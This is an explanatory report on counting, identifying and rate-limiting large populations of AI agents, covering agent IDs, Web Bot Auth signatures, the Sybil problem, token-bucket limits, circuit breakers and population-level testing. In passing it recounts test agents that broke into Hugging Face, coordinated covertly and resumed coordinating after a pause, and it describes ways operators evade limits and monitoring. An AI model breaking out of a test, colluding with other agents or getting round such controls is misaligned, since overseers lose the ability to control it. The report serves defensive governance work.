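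Confidential computing could give a regulator a reliable count of active agents while keeping customers' prompts private. It runs programs in a sealed area of the hardware that even the cloud company cannot read, and the hardware produces cryptographic evidence of which program is running. Used alone, this would make monitoring harder, because it hides activity from the cloud company. But the sealed area could also contain a small program that reports only the number of active agents, and the evidence would show that nobody had replaced it.

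According to Ansari, Google and Nvidia sell suitable technology, but none of the four main model providers in the review yet offers sealed inference through its ordinary interface. Ansari expects integration to take two to three years. Mathematical proofs of what a model computed are a more distant alternative, because producing them takes far too much time and computing power for frontier models. Both methods can show that a record is accurate, but someone still has to decide whether a record of 20,000 agents is cause for concern.

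### How much happens out of sight?

No source seems to measure directly how much agent activity runs outside hosted services. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* reports the closest figure, from France's competition authority: OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84% of the global AI agent market in May 2026. The remaining share, less than 16%, includes other hosted services, so the self-hosted share of that market must be smaller. But the authority used data from Sensor Tower, which tracks apps and websites and would probably miss agents running on private servers.

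The popularity of open-weight models is also a poor guide to how many people run them themselves. a16z, an investor in OpenRouter, reports in *Open source rising* that three developers of open-weight models accounted for about 45% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week. All of that use went through a hosted service, even though the customers could have downloaded the models. Many people evidently choose an open-weight model because it is cheap and are happy to let someone else run it.

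As a rough guess, open-weight models process 20% to 40% of all agent tokens, and operators run a quarter to a half of that work themselves. Self-hosted agents would then account for 5% to 20% of all agent tokens. The lower end seems more likely because the three largest companies hold so much of the market. But small models use less hardware per agent, so the self-hosted share of agents could be larger than the share of tokens. Even at 5%, no model provider could see half a million agents in a population of 10 million. Some of these would run on rented chips, where a cloud company would at least know the customer.

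The share is probably higher among sub-frontier agents, which matter most here. Frontier models are mostly available only through their developers, while sub-frontier agents are more likely to use a model that anyone can download. Goemans and colleagues add that when extra inference brings open-weight models closer to proprietary ones, malicious actors need the proprietary models less. Monitoring hosted services may therefore cover most of the world's agent activity but a much smaller part of the activity that frontier safeguards already miss.

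Websites and networks can observe the agents that use them, even if those agents run on private machines. The moderator of DseWiki, for example, noticed the agents' edits without access to OpenAI's records. But automated traffic is now so common that it is weak evidence of AI agents. By June 2026, automated programs made 57.5% of web-page requests, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare that PPC Land cites, and most of these programs may not be AI agents.

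Telling agents from people by their behaviour also produces false alarms. *Identifying agentic automation*, from the security company Akamai, describes a detector that looks at how visitors move through a website. The people it wrongly flagged as agents tended to open a page, click one link and leave. A website that correctly recognised 1,000 visitors as agents would still face the Sybil problem, because one operator might be running them all.

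## Would identifying agents show who is behind them?

An agent ID is a verifiable identifier that links an agent to facts about it, such as who operates it. Websites could use IDs to check whether many agents share an operator, wherever the model runs. A model provider can link accounts only on its own servers. How much IDs reveal depends on who checked those facts and on whether operators with something to hide would give their agents IDs.

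### What an agent ID could contain

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an ID as having two parts, an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string for one instance, such as a single chat session. The attributes are any facts about the instance that others might need. Identifying the instance matters because copies of one model can behave differently, for example if an attacker hijacks one of them. Existing credentials, such as the tokens customers use to access a service, usually identify a user or device and don't follow an agent from one service to another.

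Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add two processes that would supply some of these facts. Identity binding means checking who a person or company is and linking them to an agent, much as a registry links a car's number plate to its owner. Certification means making, checking and withdrawing claims about an agent. A full ID might contain:

| Field | Example | What it lets others do |
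|---|---|---|
| Instance | A unique string for this agent | Block or report this agent without affecting other copies |
| Model | Name, version and a link to safety tests | Notice that many agents share a model and perhaps its flaws |
| Operator | A company, or a confidential reference to a person | Count the agents under one owner and hold the owner responsible |
| Parent | The ID of the agent that created this one | Trace a group of agents to its origin |
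| Permissions | May spend up to $200 | Refuse requests that exceed them |
| Certifications | An auditor found no sign of hijacking | Decide whether to share sensitive data |
| Incidents and contact | Past complaints and an address for new ones | Judge the agent's record and ask someone to stop it |

The parent field is particularly useful against a single operator with many agents. In one scenario from the 2024 paper, a user tells an agent to organise scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies to make them. If the telephone service records each calling agent's ID, investigators can follow the parent links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that investigators could probably also do this by tracing internet addresses, but more slowly.

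When agents from the 5,000 firms overload a benefits office, the operator and contact fields would help the office most. It would learn that the 100,000 extra appeals came from separate firms, and it could ask each firm to pause. The office mainly needs a way to reach the firms, because there is no wrongdoing to prove.

An ID can reveal different information to different parties. A website might learn only that a verified person is responsible for the agent, while a court could order whoever holds that person's name to reveal it.

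### One signed request

Anyone can type a false name into a web request, so an ID needs protection against forgery. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, provides this with a pair of keys. The private key makes signatures, and the matching public key lets anyone check them but not make new ones. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure. Suppose a travel company's agent wants to read an airline's fares:

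1. The travel company creates the two keys. It publishes the public key on its own website and keeps the other secret.
2. The agent writes its request and uses the private key to sign at least the name of the airline's website. It also signs the address of the public key and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The agent sends the request and the signature to the airline.
4. The airline's website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
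5. It checks that the signature matches the request and has not expired. If so, it can apply whatever rules it has for the travel company's agents.

The airline should then check whether the travel company has revoked the key, perhaps because a thief copied it. Web Bot Auth doesn't define a way to check this. The travel company can remove the key from its website, but the airline may keep accepting it until its saved copy expires, which takes 24 hours in the draft standard's example. Until then, a thief with 10,000 agents could sign all of their requests in the travel company's name.

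If the agent signed only the minimum, an attacker who intercepts the request could attach its signature to different requests to the airline until the signature expires, even without the key. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and agents can reduce the risk further by also signing the exact page address.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed those parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The airline knows the travel company publishes the key, but not which customer wanted the fares. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes Web Bot Auth as a way to authenticate the platform that runs the agent. A platform with a million customers could use one key for all of them,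 so if one customer ran 20,000 agents, websites would see only the platform's name.

The signature also doesn't show which model ran. An operator could register an agent with a well-tested model, then switch to an untested one and keep the same key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script with no language model can also use an agent's identity.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a stronger credential that combines a biometric check of the operator with a mathematical proof of which program ran, and describes a working prototype. The proof would make it harder to secretly swap the model, but it wouldn't reveal the agent's purpose, because the same program can write an honest refund request or a fraudulent one, depending on its instructions.

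### Standards and adoption in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on Web Bot Auth. The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for agreements between websites and agents. The group is behind schedule, since its charter called for it to submit finished specifications for approval in April. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), defines a public card on which an operator can state who it is, what its agent is for and the expected rate of its requests. Neither draft lets a website check that a particular user authorised the agent.

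Cloudflare already recognises signed agents. There seems to be no published figure for the share of agents that sign their requests, but Meunier and Major note that most web requests are unsigned.

Payment networks have begun similar schemes. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to let shops recognise approved shopping agents by their signatures. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced earlier that year, gives registered agents their own payment credentials. These schemes have an advantage over Web Bot Auth because a bank has usually already checked the cardholder's identity, but they cover only agents that buy things.

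The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still working out what an agent's identity should include. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking which facts are essential, whether an identity should last longer than one task, and how to issue and revoke keys. The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

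NIST followed with ten design principles in October. Under these principles, each agent is separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST says current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten. In November NIST was still planning a project to demonstrate the principles in practice.

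Much of this work is for organisations that want to control their own agents. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* explains that when an agent logs in with an employee's account, the records can't show whether the employee or the agent acted. If 50 agents share that account, the records also don't show how many there are. Giving each agent its own identity would fix this inside a cooperative company, but it wouldn't expose an operator who is trying to hide.

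### The Sybil problem

Signatures don't limit how many identities one operator can have. A laptop can create 5,000 key pairs in moments, and anyone who owns a web domain can publish the public keys at 5,000 different addresses under it. A website could group these addresses by domain, but an operator can buy more domains for a few dollars each. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them, and they acknowledge that an agent can abandon one address and set up another.

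Some services have made it very easy to create many identities. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, report that a single Moltbook agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts, which helps explain how 17,000 owners came to have 1.5 million agents. False identities can also be profitable. Chan and colleagues cite the case of a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it.

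**Binding each agent to a legal person** would make false identities harder to create. Tomašev and colleagues would require this before an agent could enter the controlled market they propose. A central register would hold a permanent ID for each agent, linked to the verified identity of its owner. An operator's 60,000 agents would then all appear under one owner, unless the operator used stolen identities, shell companies or people willing to lend their names. If a borrowed name cost $100, spreading the agents across 600 names would cost $60,000. A profitable fraud could cover that, although any of the 600 people might talk to the police.

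**A limit per owner** makes binding more useful. A cap of 20 agents per person would have limited Moltbook's 17,000 owners to 340,000 agents in total. But a large company may have good reasons to run thousands, so someone would have to decide which owners to exempt. A cap also does little about an uncoordinated population. Each of the 5,000 appeals firms runs 20 agents, so they would all comply with the cap, and their agents would still overload the office.

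**Deposits** put a price on misconduct. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent should have to deposit money before it accepts a high-stakes task, and lose the money if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an operator expects to gain g from misusing one agent and has a probability q of losing its deposit, D. The deposit makes misuse unprofitable only if:

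D > g / q

If the gain is $500 and the chance of losing the deposit is 25%, D must exceed $2,000. An operator with 60,000 agents would need to deposit more than $120 million. But an honest firm with 20 agents would need more than $40,000, which it might not have, even though it would get the money back. In the benefits example, deposits would exclude poorer firms without deterring the rest, because no agent is doing anything that would forfeit its deposit.

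**Passing IDs on to new agents** closes a loophole in the other remedies, under which an operator could register one agent and let it create 10,000 unregistered ones. Tomašev and colleagues would extend the ownership requirement to agents that other agents help to create, so a service could count all 10,000 under one owner.

An AI company could record this link automatically when one of its agents creates another on its servers. But Chan and colleagues point out that a user could break the link by copying an agent's inputs into a new session by hand. An operator that runs agents on its own machines could leave out the parent's ID, and the service would have no independent record with which to detect the omission.

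### Would harmful operators carry IDs?

A fraudster has no obvious reason to give his agent an ID. Chan and colleagues reply that services could create a reason. A telephone company could refuse to connect an agent without an ID, and a bank could require one for large transfers. Other services could let unidentified agents in but slow them down. Honest operators would then give their agents IDs to get better service, and governments could make IDs mandatory where the stakes are highest.

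This works well when the agent needs something from a service that can refuse it. Scam calls need telephone lines, and stolen money usually has to pass through an account. It works poorly when the agent breaks in or poses as someone else, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

A service also has to recognise that an unidentified visitor is an agent. A missing signature tells it almost nothing today, as Meunier and Major stress, because most people and programs don't sign either. That would change for agents if nearly all honest ones signed. Suppose a website has a million visitors, half of them people and half agents. One agent in 100 is harmful, and 5% of the harmful agents sign:

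| Share of honest agents that sign | Harmful share of unsigned agents | Harmful share of all unsigned visitors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 49% | 0.9% |

When 99% of honest agents sign, about half of the unsigned agents are harmful, and the website could reasonably refuse them all. But if it can't tell agents from people, refusing every unsigned visitor would turn away 500,000 people along with the 4,750 unsigned harmful agents, or more than 100 people for each harmful agent.

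The website could ask visitors to prove that they are human. Chan and colleagues suggested using CAPTCHAs as an interim measure and requiring ID from anyone who fails. They expected software to get better at passing these tests. Slowing every unsigned visitor to human speed would avoid the need to identify agents, but 60,000 agents at human speed can still do as much as 60,000 people.

Services could instead attract agents to a separate entrance that is faster and more reliable but requires an ID. In 2025, Chan and colleagues thought this might work because agents struggled with websites designed for people, but they warned that the advantage might not last. By 2026, OpenAI's agents could make thousands of edits to an ordinary wiki. Services can still offer higher speeds or lower prices, but those matter less to an operator who values secrecy.

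For sub-frontier agents, an ID requirement has the advantage of applying regardless of how capable the model is or where it runs. It could make large-scale fraud more expensive if telephone companies and banks enforced it together, but it would do little against agents that copy themselves onto hacked machines.

### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

An ID that works on every website can also reveal what its user does across them. Chan and colleagues compare such IDs with the cookies that advertisers use to track people. A personal assistant that runs for years might visit the websites of a clinic, a bank and a political party on its owner's behalf. Even if the ID doesn't include a name, the times and details of those visits could identify the owner. An attacker could also use an ID to single out a valuable agent and try to trick it into making payments.

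*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a website separate wanted from unwanted automated traffic without tying each request to a particular sender. This would suit a website that mainly wants to control its load, but it would be less useful to a benefits office that wants to know which firms to call, or to police looking for a fraudster. A trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them only for legal action, but a data breach or an overreaching government could then expose many people at once.

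Strict requirements would also exclude some honest operators. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a possible two-tier web where identified agents have broad access and anonymous ones face restrictions. A whistleblower, a person without official documents or a hobbyist who runs a small open-weight model might end up in the lower tier. For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest something like Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues free security certificates to websites. But if anyone can get a free ID without proving who they are, one person can easily get 5,000. The paper recommends limited trials that focus on large payments and contact with people, with agents without IDs still allowed to use the services.

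Whoever issues IDs could cut an operator off from every service that requires one by refusing or cancelling the operator's ID. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, agents that breach trust could lose their credentials automatically. A mistaken decision against an owner could stop all of that owner's agents at once, so owners would need a quick way to appeal.

An issuer may also be careless. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did no checks. One study found that TRUSTe-certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, perhaps because dubious sites had the most to gain from a certificate.

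A stolen key could do even more damage. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) recounts how foreign attackers used a company's stolen signing key to forge access tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. With an ID issuer's key, a thief could create any number of agents that appeared to have verified owners. Web Bot Auth needs no central issuer because anyone with a website can publish a key, but that also means it can't show that 5,000 keys belong to 5,000 different operators.

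## Can rate limits hold down the size and speed of a population?

A rate limit caps how many requests an account, agent or group can make, or how many actions it can take, in a given time. It can slow a population down without anyone having to decide whether the agents are harmful. All four large providers that Ansari reviewed already enforce rate limits, and a regulator could restrict how much computing agents get just by lowering those limits. The effect on a population depends on what the limit counts and whether it applies to the combined activity of all of one owner's agents.

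### The token-bucket algorithm

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a page for software developers, the company enforces its limits with an algorithm called the token bucket. These tokens are permits and have nothing to do with the word fragments that models process. The bucket holds at most B permits and gains r new ones every second until it is full. Each request uses up one permit, and the service refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. In t seconds, a customer can therefore make at most this many requests:

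B + rt

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of an operation with a bucket of 100 permits, which sets the largest burst of requests, and a refill rate of 20 permits a second, which sets the long-run speed. A customer who starts with a full bucket can make 1,300 requests in the first minute, but only 1,200 a minute after that.

A simpler method would reset a counter at the start of every minute. Under a limit of 50 requests a minute, a customer could send 50 in the last second of one minute and 50 more in the first second of the next. The token bucket can prevent this because it adds permits continuously. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second, which leaves almost no room for bursts. A small bucket matters for populations because a thousand agents that all start work on the hour create a burst, even if each is idle the rest of the time.

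### What a limit can count

| What the limit counts | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 4,000 a minute to one model | Very long requests |
| Tokens | 2 million new input tokens a minute | Many agents that each add little new text |
| Actions | Three posts on an agent's first day | More posts from more agents |
| Money | $500 a month | A short burst by many agents |
| New agents | 300 a minute | Steady growth if agents never stop |

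Token limits restrict agents less than they seem to, because Anthropic doesn't count input stored from earlier requests, which is most of what agents read. Suppose that five times a minute, an agent rereads 262,000 stored tokens and adds 1,000 new ones. It processes about 1.3 million tokens a minute, but only 5,000 count towards the limit. A limit of 2 million input tokens a minute therefore allows 400 of these agents, but would allow only one if stored tokens counted.

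A rate limit on creating agents caps how fast a population grows, but it caps the population's size only if agents also stop running. Anthropic allows each customer of its hosted agent service 300 creation requests a minute, enough to start a million agents in about 56 hours. At that rate, the population levels off at 18,000 if each agent runs for an hour, or 432,000 if each runs for a day. To control size directly, a service would have to cap how many agents one owner can run at the same time. An operator can also avoid the creation limit by using its own scaffold and sending ordinary requests to the model.

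Some limits restrict how quickly a customer's usage can grow. Anthropic lets a customer's use of a model rise by only a fixed amount above its recent peak each minute. OpenAI advises customers who use more than a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 85 minutes, which gives the company some time to notice a surge. However, Anthropic exempts batch jobs, in which a customer submits up to 100,000 requests together and waits for the answers. Batches are little use to an agent that needs each answer before its next step, but someone could use one to write 100,000 fraudulent letters.

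### How many agents fit in one account?

In May 2026, Ansari recorded Anthropic's published limits as 50 requests a minute in the lowest tier and 4,000 in the highest. Suppose each agent needs five requests a minute. An account then supports 10 agents in the lowest tier and 800 in the highest, so a million agents need 100,000 accounts or 1,250. By late 2026, Anthropic had raised the limits for its newest models:

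| Tier | Requests a minute | Agents per account | Accounts for a million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest, May 2026 | 50 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Highest, May 2026 | 4,000 | 800 | 1,250 |
| Start, late 2026 | 4,000 | 800 | 1,250 |
| Scale, late 2026 | 13,000 | 2,600 | 385 |

Some new customers begin below the Start tier, at limits that Anthropic doesn't list. But most models have their own limits, so a Start customer who used all ten listed groups of models could make 25,000 requests a minute, enough for 5,000 agents.

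The monthly spending cap is much stricter for agents that run all the time. If a request costs a tenth of a cent, an agent making five a minute costs $216 a month. The Start tier's cap of $500 would pay for only two such agents, and the Scale tier's cap of $200,000 for about 925. A million agents would cost $216 million a month, so most operators would run out of money before they ran out of accounts. The cap limits short attacks less. A Start account could run 800 agents for about two hours before it reached $500, and 1,250 accounts could run a million agents for the same two hours at a total cost of $625,000.

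Opening the accounts needn't add much to the cost of running the agents. Under an older version of its rules, Anthropic placed a customer in the lowest tier after a $5 credit purchase and in the highest after a $400 one. The operator would have had to buy $500,000 of credit to open either 100,000 accounts in the lowest tier or 1,250 in the highest, and could then have spent that credit on running the agents.

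A limit on each agent is weaker still, because the total allowed rises with the population. If every agent may take five actions a minute, a million agents may take five million. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this by setting their limits for a whole organisation, so creating more access keys or users doesn't raise the limit. But an operator that registers 1,250 organisations gets 1,250 allowances. To restrict the total, the provider has to apply a single allowance to everything a verified owner runs, or to a group of accounts that appear to belong together.

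Resellers complicate rate limiting because all their customers share one organisation's allowance. OpenAI recommends that businesses built on its models set a usage limit for each user and consider a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. Without per-user limits, one heavy user could use up the shared allowance.

### Where a limit can sit

| Who sets the limit | What it can cap | Does it apply to agents on the operator's own hardware? |
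|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, tokens, spending and new agents | No |
| Cloud company | Machines rented or launched | No |
| Website or public service | Posts, logins, applications | Yes, if it can group the agents' requests |
| Bank or payment network | Number and value of payments | Yes, when the agents use the accounts it controls |

Cloud companies' limits on launching machines are a poor guide to population size. An older version of AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes a limit that lets a customer launch 1,000 virtual machines at once and two more each second after that. That would allow 8,200 machines in the first hour, or 164,000 agents if each machine ran 20. Cloud companies usually also cap how much computing power a customer can have running at once, which would restrict a population more.

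An operator with its own chips avoids the provider's and the cloud company's limits. Its hardware still limits how many agents it can run, and the agents still need other people's services to do most things. A benefits office can cap the appeals it accepts from each firm, and a bank can cap the transfers from each account, without knowing which model the agents use. Limits set by these services are the most useful against sub-frontier agents, because those agents are more likely to run on private machines.

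Websites have trouble applying rate limits because they may be able to identify a visitor without an account only by internet address, and an operator can rent thousands of addresses. Payment limits are harder to avoid where the bank has checked who owns each account. Neither kind stops agents that spread by breaking into other people's computers without going through a service that could limit them. Ansari judges rate limits partly effective even against a government that runs AI on its own platform. That seems generous, since such a government could turn off its own limits.

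### Moltbook's limits

Moltbook, the social network for agents, changed its rules several times in early 2026. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) used old copies of the site's instruction files to date the changes, then compared the agents' behaviour in the days before and after each one. From 8 February, the rules limited new agents to three posts, 20 comments and one new community each in their first 24 hours. The average number of first-day actions fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0.

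The number of new agents nearly tripled over the same period, from 24,478 in the week before the change to 68,629 in the week after. Multiplying the averages by these numbers gives a less impressive result for posts:

| New agents' first-day activity | Week before | Week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per agent | 32.9 | 4.0 | −88% |
| All actions | About 806,000 | About 272,000 | −66% |
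| Posts per agent | 3.78 | 3.57 | −6% |
| All posts | About 92,500 | About 245,000 | +165% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the 88% fall to the new caps, but the caps can't explain all of it. Actions other than posts fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4, although the rules still allowed 20 comments. The average number of posts also stayed above the supposed maximum of three, so the site may not have fully enforced that cap. Three days before the caps, Moltbook had changed how often agents checked the site, and a few days after the caps, many agents switched from discussion to mass posting.

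An earlier limit of 100 comments a day had no visible effect on the site as a whole, perhaps because so many new agents arrived soon afterwards. A cap on agents per owner might not have helped either. Of the 106,916 X accounts that Zerhoudi and colleagues found linked to agents, all but eight controlled exactly one agent. The researchers take this as evidence that there were no bot farms, but the data would look the same if one person had created many X accounts.

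### Circuit breakers

Unlike a fixed limit, which applies at all times, a circuit breaker slows or stops activity only when a measurement of the whole system passes a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues include circuit breakers in their proposal for a controlled market where agents would trade and work together.

The triggers would be collective signals, including a rapid rise in how often agents interact, a single group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools at a high rate. Related controls would respond when an agent creates others unusually quickly, or when success rates on test tasks suddenly jump.

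The response would have several levels. The mildest would raise the cost of transactions or limit the request rate for the fastest agents or for one part of the market. Stronger responses would quarantine agents, give them strict resource quotas, or disable risky functions such as tools for self-modification. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity. To stop a task fully, the system would also have to track every part that one agent had delegated to another.

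A halt would automatically trigger an investigation, and full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. Tomašev and colleagues also want a safe way to resume interrupted work if the pause turns out to have been unnecessary.

The proposal gives no numerical thresholds and reports no trial, but the benefits office can serve as an example. The office can decide 200,000 appeals a week, and the 5,000 firms' agents, filing 20 a week for each firm, raise the number filed from 150,000 to 250,000. The office could set its circuit breaker at 180,000 and, once appeals passed that number, accept only ten a week from each firm. The total would then fall to 200,000, which is as many as the office can decide.

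The Hugging Face breach also suggests why it matters to monitor agents' combined activity. About 1,200 frontier agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files over roughly six days, or about ten a day for each agent. Almost any limit on individual agents would have allowed that. But OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated, so the normal number was zero, and a breaker set at even 1,000 a day in total would have tripped.

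### What happened on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% in a day. Under the current American rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The first threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020. On three of those days, the index closed lower than the level at which trading had stopped. The pauses may still have prevented something worse, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

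A much shorter pause seems to have helped in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated selling contributed to a fall of about 9% within the day. A Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, after which prices began to recover. The market-wide breakers didn't trip, because the fall didn't reach their 10% threshold.

China had a worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016, it introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall in share prices and closure for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on the first day and again on the fourth, and the regulator then suspended the system. A common explanation is that investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, which made a stop more likely. Agents that know a threshold is near might likewise rush to finish their work. Tomašev and colleagues propose hiding the details of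 monitoring from the agents, but that would make it harder for honest businesses to plan for a halt.

Unlike most services, an exchange also controls the place where trading happens, has a clear measure of trouble, and has traders who can use the pause to reconsider. If one website stops accepting posts from agents, their operators can send the agents to another. A malicious operator might trip a breaker deliberately, for example by flooding the benefits office so that it cuts every honest firm's allowance. A pause is useful only if someone investigates during it. When OpenAI resumed its cyber tests in July after a short stop, its staff still didn't understand that the agents had been coordinating, and the agents soon coordinated again.

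### Charging for each action

A quota caps the number of actions an operator can take, while a fee charges for each one. In the earlier fraud example, 100,000 agents send 20 million messages a day and deceive 2,000 people. If each victim loses $50, the operator takes in $100,000 a day, an average of half a cent per message. A fee of one cent per message would cost the operator $200,000 a day. Someone who sends 40 honest messages a day would pay 40 cents.

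Unlike a quota, a fee can't be avoided by opening more accounts, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which accounts share an owner. But every relevant service would have to charge it, and if an operator used stolen accounts, their owners would pay. A fee also does little to stop a few very profitable actions. If one message in 10,000 found a victim and each victim lost $5,000, the fee would have to exceed 50 cents a message to make the scheme unprofitable, which would make much ordinary communication too expensive.

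Tomašev and colleagues suggest fees that depend on how much an action harms others. In their example, agents share a database, and useless entries make it slower and less accurate for everyone. An agent would pay a high fee to add information 95% identical to what is already there, and a low fee to add something new and verifiable. They acknowledge that repeated information is sometimes useful. They also consider a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, modelled on proposed taxes on financial trades, but acknowledge that it has risks.

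Whether a limit or a fee works better depends on how the harm grows. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a limit on quantity tends to be better than a price when damage rises steeply beyond some level. This applies to the benefits office, where extra appeals do little harm until they exceed its capacity. A fee would also deter the poorest claimants first, including people with strong cases. A fee is better suited to junk messages, because each one does roughly the same harm.

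### Governance graphs

Rules can also respond to what an agent has done. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "governance graph", a formal description of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Monitors would apply the rules while the agents run, using rewards and penalties to make compliance the agents' best option.

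A simple graph for the benefits office might have three states: good standing, restricted and suspended. A firm in good standing could file 20 appeals a week. If reviewers confirmed that its agents had filed duplicates, the office would restrict it to five a week, and suspend it after a second offence. A restricted firm would return to good standing after a month without problems. This system would give careful firms more freedom than careless ones, whereas a quota treats them alike.

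Pierucci and colleagues worry mainly about capable agents that ignore their instructions or learn to collude, and they want outside rules that don't depend on the agents' good intentions. The Moltbook study gives only weak support to this approach. The site at first only advised agents to vote for good posts, then made voting a step in their checklist around 1 March. Afterwards, the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with upvotes fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. A checklist works only if the agent follows it, and an operator can replace the checklist on a private machine. Penalties have little effect if a suspended operator can return under a new name, so a governance graph, like a quota, needs verified ownership. The graph for the benefits office would not have prevented the backlog either, because every firm was in good standing.

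### Costs and blind spots

Any limit strict enough to restrict a harmful population will also stop some legitimate work. When the benefits office limits each firm to ten appeals a week, 50,000 genuine appeals have to wait at the firms instead of at the office, and some claimants may miss a deadline. An exception for urgent cases would help them, but agents would soon learn to describe every case as urgent.

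Existing limits are also looser for large customers. Anthropic's spending cap is 400 times as high in the Scale tier as in the Start tier, and its largest customers negotiate their own terms with no standard cap. OpenAI raises a customer's tier automatically as its total purchases grow. These rules may restrict a university research group more than a well-funded criminal who has paid every bill, although a long record of payment is some evidence of honesty.

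Anthropic says its limits are meant to prevent abuse, reduce accidental overspending and share resources fairly. OpenAI gives similar reasons, along with managing the load on its servers. The companies didn't choose these limits to keep populations of agents safe. A limit based on server capacity will tend to rise when the company buys more chips, even if the outside world is no better able to cope with more agents. Anthropic's lowest published limit for its newest models rose 80-fold in 2026, from 50 requests a minute to 4,000. A safety limit would have to be based on how much the systems at risk can handle, such as the number of appeals an office can review, and model providers usually don't know those figures.

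Slow harms can stay under any practical rate limit. In their busiest week on DseWiki, OpenAI's agents made about 13,000 edits, or 1.3 a minute. Even if each edit had taken 30 requests to a model, the whole group would have made fewer than 40 requests a minute, which was within Anthropic's lowest limit for a single account in May. The activity would have been much easier to detect on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. A circuit breaker set at 50 edits a day would have tripped almost immediately. On a busy site, the same rate of about 1,900 edits a day would not have stood out from normal traffic.

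## How can a whole population be tested?

A benefits office or a website needs to know how many agents it can handle before it can set a sensible limit, and testing one agent can't show this. A population-level evaluation tests a group of interacting agents instead. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) called for such evaluations because developers were testing systems in isolation even though those systems would soon interact. Researchers have since run several, mostly with small models playing simple games.

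### A design for a public institute

A public institute could rebuild the benefits-office example at a hundredth of its size. Fifty simulated firms would run 20 agents each, and each agent would file one appeal a week. The office could decide 2,000 appeals a week and would already receive 1,500 from the public. The test would then have six steps:

1. The institute chooses the models and operators. For example, 60% of the agents might run on one small open-weight model, 30% on another and 10% on a frontier model, with some firms more careful than others.
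2. It decides how the agents can communicate. They might have a message board, or they might see only the length of the office's queue.
3. It chooses what they share, such as the office's capacity and a database of past decisions.
4. It runs groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, and repeats each size many times.
5. It repeats every run with the same agents kept apart, then adds their appeals together and sends them to one office.
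6. It measures harm and capability in every run.

Step 5 separates the effect of interaction from the effect of the number of agents. Suppose 1,000 agents file 1,400 appeals a week when connected and 1,000 when kept apart. The number of agents alone then accounts for 1,000 of the appeals, and interaction for the other 400. A flaw that all copies of a model share would appear in both runs.

The institute can keep the office's capacity fixed or scale it with the group, and both versions are worth running. With capacity fixed at 2,000 appeals a week, 100 agents do no harm, while 1,000 add 500 appeals to the backlog every week. This version shows how many agents the office can withstand. If the office's capacity and the public's appeals shrink in proportion to the group, demand exceeds capacity by 25% at every size, so any difference between sizes must come from how the agents behave.

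The test itself needs secure boundaries, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were also taking part in a test.

### What to measure

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups into three types, according to what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. An institute could measure each of them in the simulated office, along with two other outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning | What to count |
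|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Duplicate appeals from one firm's agents |
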